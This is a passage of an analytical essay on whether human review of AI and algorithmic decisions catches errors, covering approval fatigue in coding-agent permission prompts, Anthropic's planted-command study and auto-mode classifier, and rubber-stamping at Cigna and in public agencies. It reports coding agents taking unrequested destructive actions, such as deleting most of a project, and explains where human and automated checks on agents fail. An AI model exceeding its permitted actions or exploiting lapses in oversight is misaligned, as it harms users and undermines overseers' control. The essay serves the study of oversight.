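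If the AI's probabilities are accurate, following it gives a success rate equal to the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*, or 95% at *x* = 0.95. People did significantly worse than this when the AI was confident, which means they gave its prediction too little weight. Almost all of this underweighting came from overconfidence in their own information rather than distrust of the AI.

Agarwal and colleagues used these measurements to predict the accuracy of five designs, then tested them. The best design let the AI decide the statements it was confident about and sent the rest to people, who saw its prediction. But people did about as well on the rest without the prediction, because an uncertain prediction gave them little information. When people had to decide every statement, showing the prediction improved accuracy significantly, and a three-level signal worked about as well as an exact probability.

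A score may be least useful in the queue where reviewers see it, because a good filter has already removed the cases with confident scores. But hiding the score can do harm, since the clinicians missed more treatments when the model withheld its predictions. The participants in the fact-checking experiment also had no special knowledge, unlike a programmer who knows what she asked an agent to do.

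Human review also adds less as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, the best design would still send people a substantial but much smaller share of statements, and would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation. This estimate covers factual claims with known answers, so it does not measure how much human judgement adds when the answer depends on what the user wanted.

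### Whether explanations help

In the branch example, an explanation could keep the programmer from counting the same evidence twice. If the label read "probably safe because the branch names look old", she would know that the filter was using only evidence she already had.

Explanations often fail to protect people from wrong advice. An earlier experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium*, found that visual explanations did not eliminate the harm from systematically biased recommendations. Umerenkov and colleagues found that written explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained significant errors. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the screen showed how much each applicant's gender and nationality counted, and the biased AI still shifted the results. But everyone who used the AI saw those details,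 so the experiment cannot show whether the details reduced the effect.

Practice does not necessarily help either. In an experiment its researchers described in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to ignore poor recommendations over several rounds, even when told how the algorithm worked. The researchers acknowledge that oversight sometimes works, and give the example of child-welfare workers who corrected wrong algorithmic advice.

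According to a Stanford analysis cited by Spatola (2026) in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, explanations help only if checking them is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to check. Suppose a programmer is reviewing a machine's recommendation to delete some code branches. The programmer can easily check the explanation "Nobody has used these branches for a year" if the log is one click away, but can't check "This resembles past safe deletions" without a way to inspect the comparison.

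Chanda and colleagues found that citations can mislead, even though they seem easy to check. In their study, physicians rated whether each source supported CORA's answer before deciding whether to change their own.

| | At least one source judged supportive | No source judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
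| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians who found no support for a wrong answer nearly always rejected it, while most of those who thought they had found support accepted it. A source can discuss the relevant disease or drug without showing that the answer is correct. But the second row contains only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not control which sources seemed supportive, so physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously.

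A direct warning about reliability may work better than an argument for the answer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test. For each case, this group saw a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light based on the average assessment of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

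The trial cannot separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. The light gives the physician new evidence only to the extent that the other models make different mistakes. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so there was no particular reason for the other models to make the same ones. But if all the models misread an ambiguous case in the same way, the light would turn green and give the physician another reason to accept the error.

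## How attention falls as approvals repeat

By the time Claude Code asks about the branch deletion, the programmer may have approved fifty harmless commands that afternoon. She may then be less likely to stop the fifty-first, which people usually call approval fatigue. Several processes could cause this, and they have different remedies.

### Vigilance, habituation and distrust

Vigilance decline, which Mackworth studied, is a fall in detection as a person spends longer on watch. Researchers can test for it by comparing people who have answered the same number of prompts over different lengths of time. If those who took two hours catch fewer planted bad commands than those who took twenty minutes, time on the task is a likely cause.

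Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus, so the number of repetitions matters more than the elapsed time. Its distinguishing sign is that the response recovers when the stimulus changes. A programmer who has stopped reading the usual prompt will look at one with a new layout, even though she is no more rested and has no new reason to expect danger. Eye tracking, or the time she takes before clicking, can measure this recovery.

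Learned distrust comes from experience with alarms that are usually false. Researchers can identify it by changing the share of false alarms while keeping the number, pace and appearance of all alarms the same. A run of true alarms should make a distrustful person take them seriously again, while a new layout should have little effect. Distrust overlaps with the effect of prevalence on decision thresholds, but a higher threshold doesn't give a person reason to stop looking for evidence.

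In ordinary work the three processes increase together. After fifty harmless prompts, the programmer has worked for longer, seen the same box more often and had more false alarms. A falling catch rate therefore doesn't show which process caused it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests warning signs an organisation could monitor, such as review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or a reviewer who asks for no further information when the stakes rise. The organisation couldn't use these signs to tell the processes apart either.

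Much of the writing on approval fatigue assumes the decline in attention instead of measuring it. Turan, for example, compares a filter that escalates five actions a day with one that escalates five hundred and wears out its reviewer, but describes the results as modelling, not a study of people.

### Anthropic's planted commands

Anthropic measured this decline in a study of 1,053 paid testers, which it published in August 2026 when it made auto mode the default for most of its plans. A research vendor recruited the testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

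The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the auto mode classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked six that the classifier had allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

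Testers blocked 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked (137 of 937) but only 5% of those it allowed (6 of 116). The testers and the classifier therefore tended to miss the same commands. If their errors had been unrelated, the testers would have blocked about 16 of the 116. Letting either one block a command would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

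The 5% is imprecise because it rests on only six cases, but its 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 11% is still below 15%. Some of the commands may have looked less dangerous than others. Tester fatigue is less likely to explain the overlap, because the classifier's block rate did not change with the length of the session. Anthropic does not say how many different commands it planted. If there were only a few, the 116 could be repeats of one or two that were hard to recognise, and the interval would be too narrow.

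A second reviewer of escalated cases is most valuable when she catches what the filter misses, but people in this test did worst on the commands the filter missed.

### How much of the failure was fatigue

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If they had kept blocking 17% throughout, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143, so the decline within sessions accounts for only about 36 of the 910 dangerous approvals. Most testers would have approved the command even if it had come near the start.

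Some testers may already have been habituated to approving prompts by earlier work with coding agents. Others may not have understood the command, or may have understood it but not cared because none of their own files were at risk. A tester paid to finish a coding task might also have assumed that approving prompts was part of the job.

Even the fall from 17% to 5% may partly reflect which testers were still answering prompts. Anthropic does not report how many testers saw the planted command late or whether its timing was random. People who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late group could have included more testers who were careless from the start.

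A sensible change in the testers' threshold for approval doesn't explain these approvals well, because it should affect doubtful commands, not clearly dangerous ones. A tester who read the planted command, understood it and cared about the outcome should have refused it at any point in the session, so the test is better evidence of rubber-stamping than a high approval rate is. It can't show how many testers approved without reading, because Anthropic does not report how long they looked at the command.

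### Limits of the comparison

Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product, and the comparison favours the classifier because it covers only dangerous commands. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. A fair comparison would also count how many harmless commands each side stopped in the same sessions. Anthropic had earlier estimated that the classifier blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, which suggests that it did not do better by blocking everything, but that estimate came from different data.

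The artificial setting could have made the testers either more or less careful than usual. People working on their own code have more to lose, which should make them more careful, but they may also be more absorbed in the work and more impatient with interruptions. People usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, so the testers might have done even worse unobserved.

The more serious limit for an escalation queue is that the testers were answering ordinary, unfiltered prompts. A filtered queue would have given them fewer prompts to get used to, with more real dangers among them. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, while many escalated cases are ambiguous, and the classifier's advantage may not extend to those. Ji and colleagues found that it missed most of the unauthorised actions it examined when the scope of the request was unclear.

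In Yan's study, people who had to approve every action in a simulated day refused about 60% of the actions that went beyond the task. That is more than four times the testers' rate, even though a lounge pass is much less alarming than a dangerous shell command. Yan's participants answered only 18 prompts, each describing the action in plain language. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most, but 13.6% is clearly not a general figure for how well people review agents.

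In a comment published the day after the results, Willison accepted Anthropic's main conclusion that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He also pointed out that the classifier had let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation, mainly of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks hidden in material that an agent reads. No one seems to have independently replicated the tester study yet.

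Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, using accounts that had agreed to share their data. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions for review, and a model graded each one for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and in 2.4% of those in auto mode.

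This evidence comes from real work, which makes it more relevant than the tester study in one respect. But users chose their own mode, so those who approved commands by hand may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also depend on what the safety systems flagged. If those systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, that alone would lower the figure for auto mode.

### Why people reject plans more often than commands

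Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March 2026. But when the agent presents plans for whole tasks before starting work, users reject 39% of them. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely.

A plan is probably easier for reviewers to judge than a raw command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of how agents ask for permission, finds that summaries of plans and side-by-side views of file changes give reviewers the most information. Most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, which gives reviewers the least. A programmer can see at once that a plan to "delete every branch older than 90 days" would remove a colleague's work, but needs some effort to decode a pattern that matches the same branches.

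A plan also reaches reviewers at a natural pause, before the work begins, while a command interrupts the work. Plans are less frequent and more varied than commands, so reviewers have less repetition to get used to. All three processes should therefore lead reviewers to pay more attention to plans than to commands.

But the rejection rates don't measure attention. Someone who rejects a plan may only want to edit it. In an example from Claude CLI Mastery's unofficial guide *Plan review execute*, a user rejects a plan to create a file because the file should have a different name, and the agent revises the plan. Counting this as a caught error would be misleading. If programmers paid equal attention to plans and commands, the figures would mean that they want to change plans 13 times as often as they want to stop commands.

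A programmer who reviews the plan carefully should also approve more of the prompts that follow, because most of the commands that carry out a corrected plan ought to be acceptable. To compare how closely programmers review plans and commands, Anthropic would have to plant the same error in each, for example by putting the colleague's branch in the plan for some users and only in the deletion command for others.

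The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Agents may have proposed fewer bad commands by August, and the mix of users who still saw prompts may have changed. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, often one broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks.

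### What programmers say about their own approvals

Approval data can't show why people click. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. Respondents could give more than one answer.

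A third (33.6%) had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests were so similar that he "stopped caring". Others blamed the number of requests or a deadline. A programmer with three hours to deliver a feature said he would read nothing, test the result and ship it if it worked.

These accounts describe different processes. The interviewee who stopped caring sounds habituated, or at least convinced by experience that the requests were safe. The one with the deadline might have read everything with more time. Neither described a lapse of vigilance in Mackworth's sense, in which attention slips while a person is trying to concentrate.

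Attention also seems selective. Of the 107 respondents, 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain greater system privileges, and 63.6% at unexpected requests. If they do, their attention may fall less for an obvious deletion than for a harmless-looking command with a dangerous effect. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command, which is hard to reconcile with this, although they were different people in a different setting.

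People may also overestimate their own care. In another question, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, compared with the 47.7% who said they read requests carefully, so the answers evidently depend on the wording. Salerno and colleagues recruited through professional contacts and online communities, so they may have reached people with unusually strong views about permissions.

Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) described similar experiences with AI agents in general. They said they checked less when a task mattered little, when time was short or when the agent had succeeded repeatedly. Some kept prompting and approving while paying attention only to whether the final result worked, and some noticed only later that their oversight had slipped. People who don't know they have stopped checking can't report it, so self-reports probably understate the problem.

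Checking less can also be a reasonable response to an agent with a good record. Either way, Salerno and colleagues conclude that software that learns from past approvals should not assume that they express a lasting preference. For example, if a tired programmer approves ten deletions without reading them, the software should not treat those approvals as permission to permanently stop asking about deletions.

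### Changes over months

Some of this change takes much longer than an afternoon. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects during 2025. Each had reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents, and together they wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months. Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an early half and a late half. The share that ended in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. (It is low because many reviews only leave comments.)

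Reviewers also commented less. When reviews were sorted by the reviewer's experience, the first tenth averaged 1.01 comments on specific lines of code and the last tenth 0.79, a fall of 22%. The people whose approval rates rose most tended to reduce their comments most. Yu and colleagues think this fits habituation better than justified trust, because they would expect someone who had merely come to trust the agents to keep inspecting the code as thoroughly as before.

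That inference is weak because better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments, since a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to write. The companies behind the agents updated them during 2025. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality and acknowledge that they can't rule out this explanation.

There is evidence against some of the other explanations. The typical pull request did not get smaller, so the later ones were probably not much quicker to check. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell during the period, which suggests that reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. Among reviewers who dealt with several agents, approval rose by similar amounts for Copilot, Codex and Devin. This is what one would expect if the reviewers had changed, but it could also have happened if all three agents improved.

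Response times are even harder to interpret. The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours. Almost all of that time could be waiting, so the increase is not evidence of more careful review. Yu and colleagues suggest that reviewers had longer backlogs and spent less time on the code. A log that records both when a reviewer opens a case and when she decides it would separate waiting time from review time.

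Experienced users of coding agents also seem to move from approving each step to watching for trouble. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes usage data from Anthropic in which new users let every action run automatically in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users gave the agent more freedom. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often when something looked unusual, though The Decoder describes the increase as small. Fewer individual reviews therefore don't always mean less attention. But interruption can't replace approval for an irreversible command, which may finish before anyone sees it.

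### File damage with and without a prompt

Public accounts of damage by agents suggest that the absence of an approval prompt is often the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 reports about file misuse by coding agents, published between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm by the agent, and the rest describe demonstrated attacks or weaknesses.

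Zhong and colleagues classed the user's review as a cause in 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't explain what the command would do. Some reports involved both. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py", for instance, looks routine and doesn't show what the script contains. Reading it more carefully wouldn't reveal the danger, so inattention isn't to blame for an approval like that.

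The classification has no separate category for a user who received an informative prompt and approved it without reading, so the study can't show how often habituation led to damage. It does show that habituation likely leads to damage indirectly, when users switch prompts off. Zhong and colleagues attribute that decision partly to the fatigue of answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In one report, a user turned off protection against deletion so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

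These figures are not rates, because nobody knows how many uneventful sessions took place for each of the 290 reports. People publicise dramatic losses and rarely write about ordinary approvals. The causes also overlap. Failures in the software that runs the agent contributed to 218 reports and model errors to 168, so in many cases a careful reviewer was only one of several possible safeguards.

### Overridden alerts in browsers and hospitals

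Web browsers and prescribing software have interrupted people with warnings for much longer than coding agents have. Overriding a warning means going ahead despite it, much as the programmer does when she approves a doubtful command. High override rates are the usual evidence for alarm fatigue, but like approval rates, they mean little unless we know how many of the warnings deserved to be overridden.

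Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013) measured responses to more than 25 million browser warnings. Chrome users continued past 70.2% of warnings that a site's secure connection could not be verified, but only about a quarter of warnings about malicious software or fraudulent sites. For Firefox users, the figures were about a third and a tenth. Users responded differently to different kinds of warning, so they were not dismissing every one by reflex. The study did not judge whether each decision to continue was safe, but many probably were, because faulty security certificates are common on harmless sites. Browser makers have redesigned their warnings since then.

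Hospitals can judge overrides more directly by checking the patient's record. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, examined 157,483 alerts shown to doctors and other staff as they prescribed drugs. Prescribers overrode 52.6% of them. The researchers reviewed a sample of 600 overrides and judged 53% appropriate.

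The average does not show how much the results differed by type of alert. Prescribers overrode 77.4% of allergy alerts and 78.0% of recommendations based on patients' kidney function. The reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney ones. By these figures, prescribers wrongly overrode about 6% of all allergy alerts and about 69% of all kidney recommendations.

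Learned distrust could explain why prescribers ignored the allergy alerts, which were usually unhelpful. It explains the overridden kidney recommendations only if distrust spread from one type of alert to another, because most of those recommendations were worth following. Prescribers may also have disagreed with the recommendations or not known enough about the dose adjustments. Override rates are consistent with all of these explanations. A hospital that tried to reduce fatigue by switching off its most frequently overridden alerts would remove the useful kidney recommendations along with the allergy alerts.

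## Workplace rules that make agreement the easier choice

A rested reviewer who reads every case can still approve a decision she doubts, because disagreeing may take longer, require a written defence or get her into trouble. She trusts her own evidence, so this isn't automation bias. The best-documented examples come from health insurance and public administration. In several, the software's output is a denial or a warning about someone, so a reviewer who agrees with it approves the denial or warning. The bad cases are those of people the software has wrongly turned down.

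### Ten seconds to agree, ten minutes to disagree

Suppose a reviewer can agree with the software in ten seconds but needs ten minutes to open the file, look for an error and write up her reasons. Examining one case costs her an extra 590 seconds, in which she could have agreed to 59 others. Let *p* be her estimate of the chance that the case contains an error, and *V* the amount of working time she would give up to correct one. She will look if

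*p* × *V* > 590 seconds

A reviewer who would give up an hour to correct an error looks when *p* is above 16%. One who would give up only 15 minutes looks when it is above 66%, and one who would give up less than 590 seconds never looks. (This assumes that she spends the full ten minutes even if she finds nothing.)

Her threshold may be far from the best one overall. If her time costs $180 an hour and a wrong decision costs a patient $350, the check is worth making whenever *p* is above about 8%. A reviewer whose threshold is 66% will skip many cases that are worth checking. But if only 2% of decisions are wrong and nothing distinguishes them from the rest, agreeing quickly is reasonable on these figures, at least when only money is at stake.

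Under a fixed quota, the reviewer can't choose how much time to give up. The table shows what she could do in an eight-hour day.

| Cases due per day | Most she can examine | Lowest possible approval rate | Highest possible catch rate if 2% are bad | Highest possible catch rate if 29% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 40 | 92% | 100% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 31 | 97% | 100% | 11% |
| 2,000 | 14 | 99% | 35% | 2% |

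The reviewer would reach the catch rates of 100% only if she guessed correctly which files to open. With 1,000 cases a day, she must agree with the software at least 97% of the time, whether it is nearly always right or is wrong in almost a third of cases. She also has no fixed probability of error at which she will open a file. She opens the 31 most suspicious files, so if 31 others look worse, she will pass over a case that she thinks the software is as likely to have got wrong as right.

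Spatola argues that productivity targets and approval from superiors can make it rational for an official to defer to a machine, even when doing so is bad for the people affected.

### Denials signed in batches at Cigna

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, uses a process called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, to check claims for certain tests and treatments that patients have already received. Two news organisations, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, investigated it in 2023. The software checks each procedure against a list of diagnoses that Cigna accepts for it, and marks mismatches for denial. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so the mismatches go to Cigna's medical directors.

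Former Cigna employees told ProPublica that the company's doctors signed denials in batches without seeing patient records. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. At ten minutes each, those claims would have taken her about ten years of full-time work. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases.

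Former doctors said the numbers on the scorecards were total denials, so nobody can calculate from them how often a doctor overruled the software. However, 1.2 seconds gives a doctor little time to find a reason to disagree.

The speed seems to have been part of the business case rather than a side effect of a heavy workload. Former executives said that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, which made it cheaper for Cigna to pay small claims than to review them. Cigna added a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list after estimating in 2014 that this would lead it to deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Ordinary reviews of those claims would have cost more than the denials saved.

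More time would not have corrected every error. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial, so its doctors would not learn whether the other 95% of denials were right.

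Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was incorrect to describe the process as letting doctors reject claims without examining them. It added that PxDx does not deny anyone care, because the review happens after treatment.

Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, defended it on other grounds. He said PxDx let the company cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny, and that reviewing each one by hand would be an "administrative hassle". But he also said no doctor or nurse reviewed PxDx cases, which is hard to reconcile with the company's account.

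Muney's defence amounts to saying that the cases were straightforward. If the list was nearly always right, quick signatures did little harm to patients, though they also added nothing to the software's decision. Testing this would require a full review of a random sample of denials, and no such review seems to be public. The closest figures come from a different Cigna process, in which patients on its Medicare Advantage plans (private insurance mainly for people over 65) ask for approval before treatment. According to a 2023 letter from a congressional committee, reported by ProPublica, patients appealed about one in five of those denials and won about 80% of the appeals, so Cigna reversed at least 16% of all those denials. Some reversals may reflect new paperwork rather than a mistake, and nobody has shown that PxDx denials are wrong as often. If they were, ten minutes of a doctor's time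 on each would be worth the cost in the example above.

Patients sued Cigna in a California federal court in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025), they allege that its doctors used PxDx to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that Cigna, in its motion to dismiss, called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits were based on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when the company uses it.

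Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the judge dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims that Cigna had improperly denied them benefits, but let them amend those claims. He allowed some plaintiffs to proceed with claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to act in plan members' interests. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), he did so because Cigna's own requirements called for a human doctor to evaluate the need for care.

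In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". According to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, and the parties had agreed to coordinate witness interviews with a similar class action in Connecticut. Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October 2026 to approve a class of 3 million members. The court has not yet decided whether Cigna's doctors reviewed the claims.

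### Written reasons and fear of blame in Polish job centres

Cigna's doctors had almost no time or information. Staff in Poland's job centres had more of both because they interviewed each unemployed person, but they still rarely overruled the software.

From 2014 the software sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could apply for. It used 24 pieces of information, of which eight, such as age and education, were already on file. The caseworker entered the other 16 by choosing from fixed answers during an interview. A formula that the ministry kept secret turned the answers into points and recommended a profile. The caseworker had to give a justification only if she changed the recommended profile.

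Early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* show an override rate of just under 1%. Later figures were higher but still below 4%. AlgorithmWatch says overrides were rare mainly because staff lacked time, and adds that staff also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

Fear of blame can outweigh strong evidence. Suppose a caseworker is 80% sure that a profile is wrong. If she overrides it, there is a one in five chance that she has made a mistake under her own name, with her written reasons attached. If she accepts it and it is wrong, the mistake is attributed to the software. A caseworker who cares only about avoiding blame would therefore accept the profile however sure she was that it was wrong.

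The official figures probably understate how often staff disagreed with the software. Some caseworkers influenced the recommendation by choosing different answers in the questionnaire. They could then accept the new recommendation without writing a justification, and the record would show agreement. An agreement rate of 96% or 99% may therefore include cases in which the caseworker overruled the software this way. The reasons for these disagreements would also go unrecorded, so nobody could use them to improve the formula.

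Caseworkers also had limited power to improve the outcome. People in the third profile had almost no programmes available to them, and moving someone to the second profile made them eligible for more help but did not fund it. In 2011, before the reform, fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people received help from an employment programme. The ministry had also adjusted the formula so that about 60% of people would fall into the second profile and 20% into each of the others. A recommendation therefore partly reflected how the ministry wanted to divide its resources, which a caseworker could not learn from assessing the person.

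Practice varied between offices. AlgorithmWatch reports that the computer made the final decision in many areas, while in others its result was one part of a broader assessment. Every office used the same software, so the difference must have come from something else, such as local management, staffing or the people seeking work. *How context matters* (2025), a study of the Polish system, likewise argues that research on over-reliance has focused on the limits of human thinking and neglected the setting. It identifies policy, organisational, professional and technological factors that affected caseworkers' oversight.

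Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the profiling ineffective and said it could lead to discrimination. Single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to end up in the third profile. The Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018 on the narrower ground that parliament should have specified in the statute which personal data the tool could use. It did not decide whether caseworkers' review was genuine. The government abolished the profiling in 2019.

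### Dutch officials who did not know why a family was flagged

Dutch tax officials had less information about a risk score than the Polish caseworkers, who at least knew what information had gone into theirs. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to select childcare benefit applications that might contain errors or fraud, and an official manually reviewed those with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the official received no information about why the model had given an application a high score.

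An official who isn't told the reason for a score can't dispute it directly, which makes disagreeing slower and riskier. If she knew that the model had flagged a family because of its reported childcare hours, she could compare those hours with the invoices and clear the family in minutes. Without that reason, she has to check the entire file, and even if she finds nothing wrong, she may wonder whether the model detected something she missed.

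Scores shown without reasons can also hide discrimination. The Dutch tax authority's model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as one of its indicators. An official who saw only a high score could not tell that nationality had contributed to it, and so had no basis for objecting. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of applicants' nationality data.

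The wider scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and drove many into debt, also had other causes. Many families came under suspicion through investigations of whole childcare agencies rather than through the risk model. The tax authority also demanded repayment of a full year's benefit for small errors, so even officials who recognised an innocent mistake had little room to be lenient. How often officials agreed with the model does not seem to be public, so the scandal is poor evidence of how often they accepted its scores without scrutiny.

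### The Home Office's immigration recommendations

Most of the evidence about the UK's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool comes from documents that campaigners obtained and from the government's replies. IPIC applies rules to a large pool of immigration records, suggests what the Home Office might do next in each case and ranks the results by priority. An official then accepts or rejects each recommendation.

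The campaign group Privacy International argues that the tool makes accepting its recommendations the easy choice. In 2024, the Guardian reported that the tool's training manuals require officials to explain a rejection in writing, but not an acceptance. Privacy International also says officials work under "punishing targets" and backlogs, and asks what would stop them from rubber-stamping recommendations.

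The group also objects that officials have more time to reverse a rejection than an acceptance. The effect of this rule on the first decision is less obvious. An unsure official might even prefer to reject, because she would have more time to reconsider. The rule is more clearly a problem after a wrong acceptance, because the official has less time to correct it.

The Home Office told the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, that IPIC only makes recommendations, that staff can accept or reject each one, and that there are no targets for either. It also denied that the tool makes automated decisions or profiles people.

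The complaint about workload still applies even though officials have no target for acceptances. An official who must clear a certain number of cases each day is under pressure to take the quicker option, even if her manager doesn't care which one she chooses. Judging how strong that pressure is would require knowing how many cases officials handle and how long a rejection takes. No agreement rate for IPIC seems to be public either, so the claim that officials rubber-stamp its recommendations remains an allegation.

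Privacy International complained to the ICO on 18 August 2025 about the large-scale processing of migrants' personal data by IPIC and by a second tool used in electronic monitoring (*Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*). Computer Weekly reported that the Home Office could be banned from using the tools unlawfully. The ICO does not seem to have published a decision.

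### Who takes the blame

In all four systems, the organisation could say that a person made the final decision. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described one possible consequence. She argued that the human operator of an automated system can absorb most of the blame for a failure despite having had little control over it. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Much of the blame fell on the operators and pilots, although the design of the controls and the automation had contributed to their mistakes.

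A medical director's signature on a denial letter could have this effect. Van Terheyden's letter named the doctor who had signed it, and he suspected she had taken little care with his case. He would not have learned about the list, the batches or the scorecards from the letter. The Polish caseworkers' fear of repercussions also fits Elish's argument, since a caseworker who overrode a profile became answerable for it, while the people who had designed the formula did not.

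But the organisations did not escape blame in these cases. The California plaintiffs are suing Cigna's companies, not its doctors. The Dutch government resigned over the childcare scandal in 2021, and the Polish government had to abandon its system. Journalists, auditors and courts uncovered how the work was organised, which made it hard to blame individual reviewers for the results. Reviewers are more likely to take the blame for the organisation when each error comes to light separately, as when one patient appeals one letter.

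A lack of control also does not excuse everything a reviewer does. A Cigna doctor could not change the list or the scorecard, but she presented each decision she signed as a medical judgement. If she knew she had made no such judgement, she bears some responsibility for signing. An official who honestly tries to examine 1,000 cases a day bears much less responsibility.

Giving staff discretion on paper can also protect the organisation. Green (2022) argues that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms let agencies and vendors shirk accountability for the harm their systems do. He proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and present empirical evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the agency's case. Telling staff they may reject recommendations would not be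 enough, because the agency would also have to show that they can do so under their actual workload. Green's proposal applies to governments, so a private insurer would still answer mainly to its regulators and the courts.

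## Whether human review catches errors in practice

Green's proposal would make an agency prove that its planned oversight works. To do that, the agency has to know which cases were bad, and can't learn this from the reviewers' own decisions. It can plant cases with known answers, have someone else recheck real cases, wait for the consequences, or count the decisions overturned on appeal. These methods can give very different results for the same reviewers.

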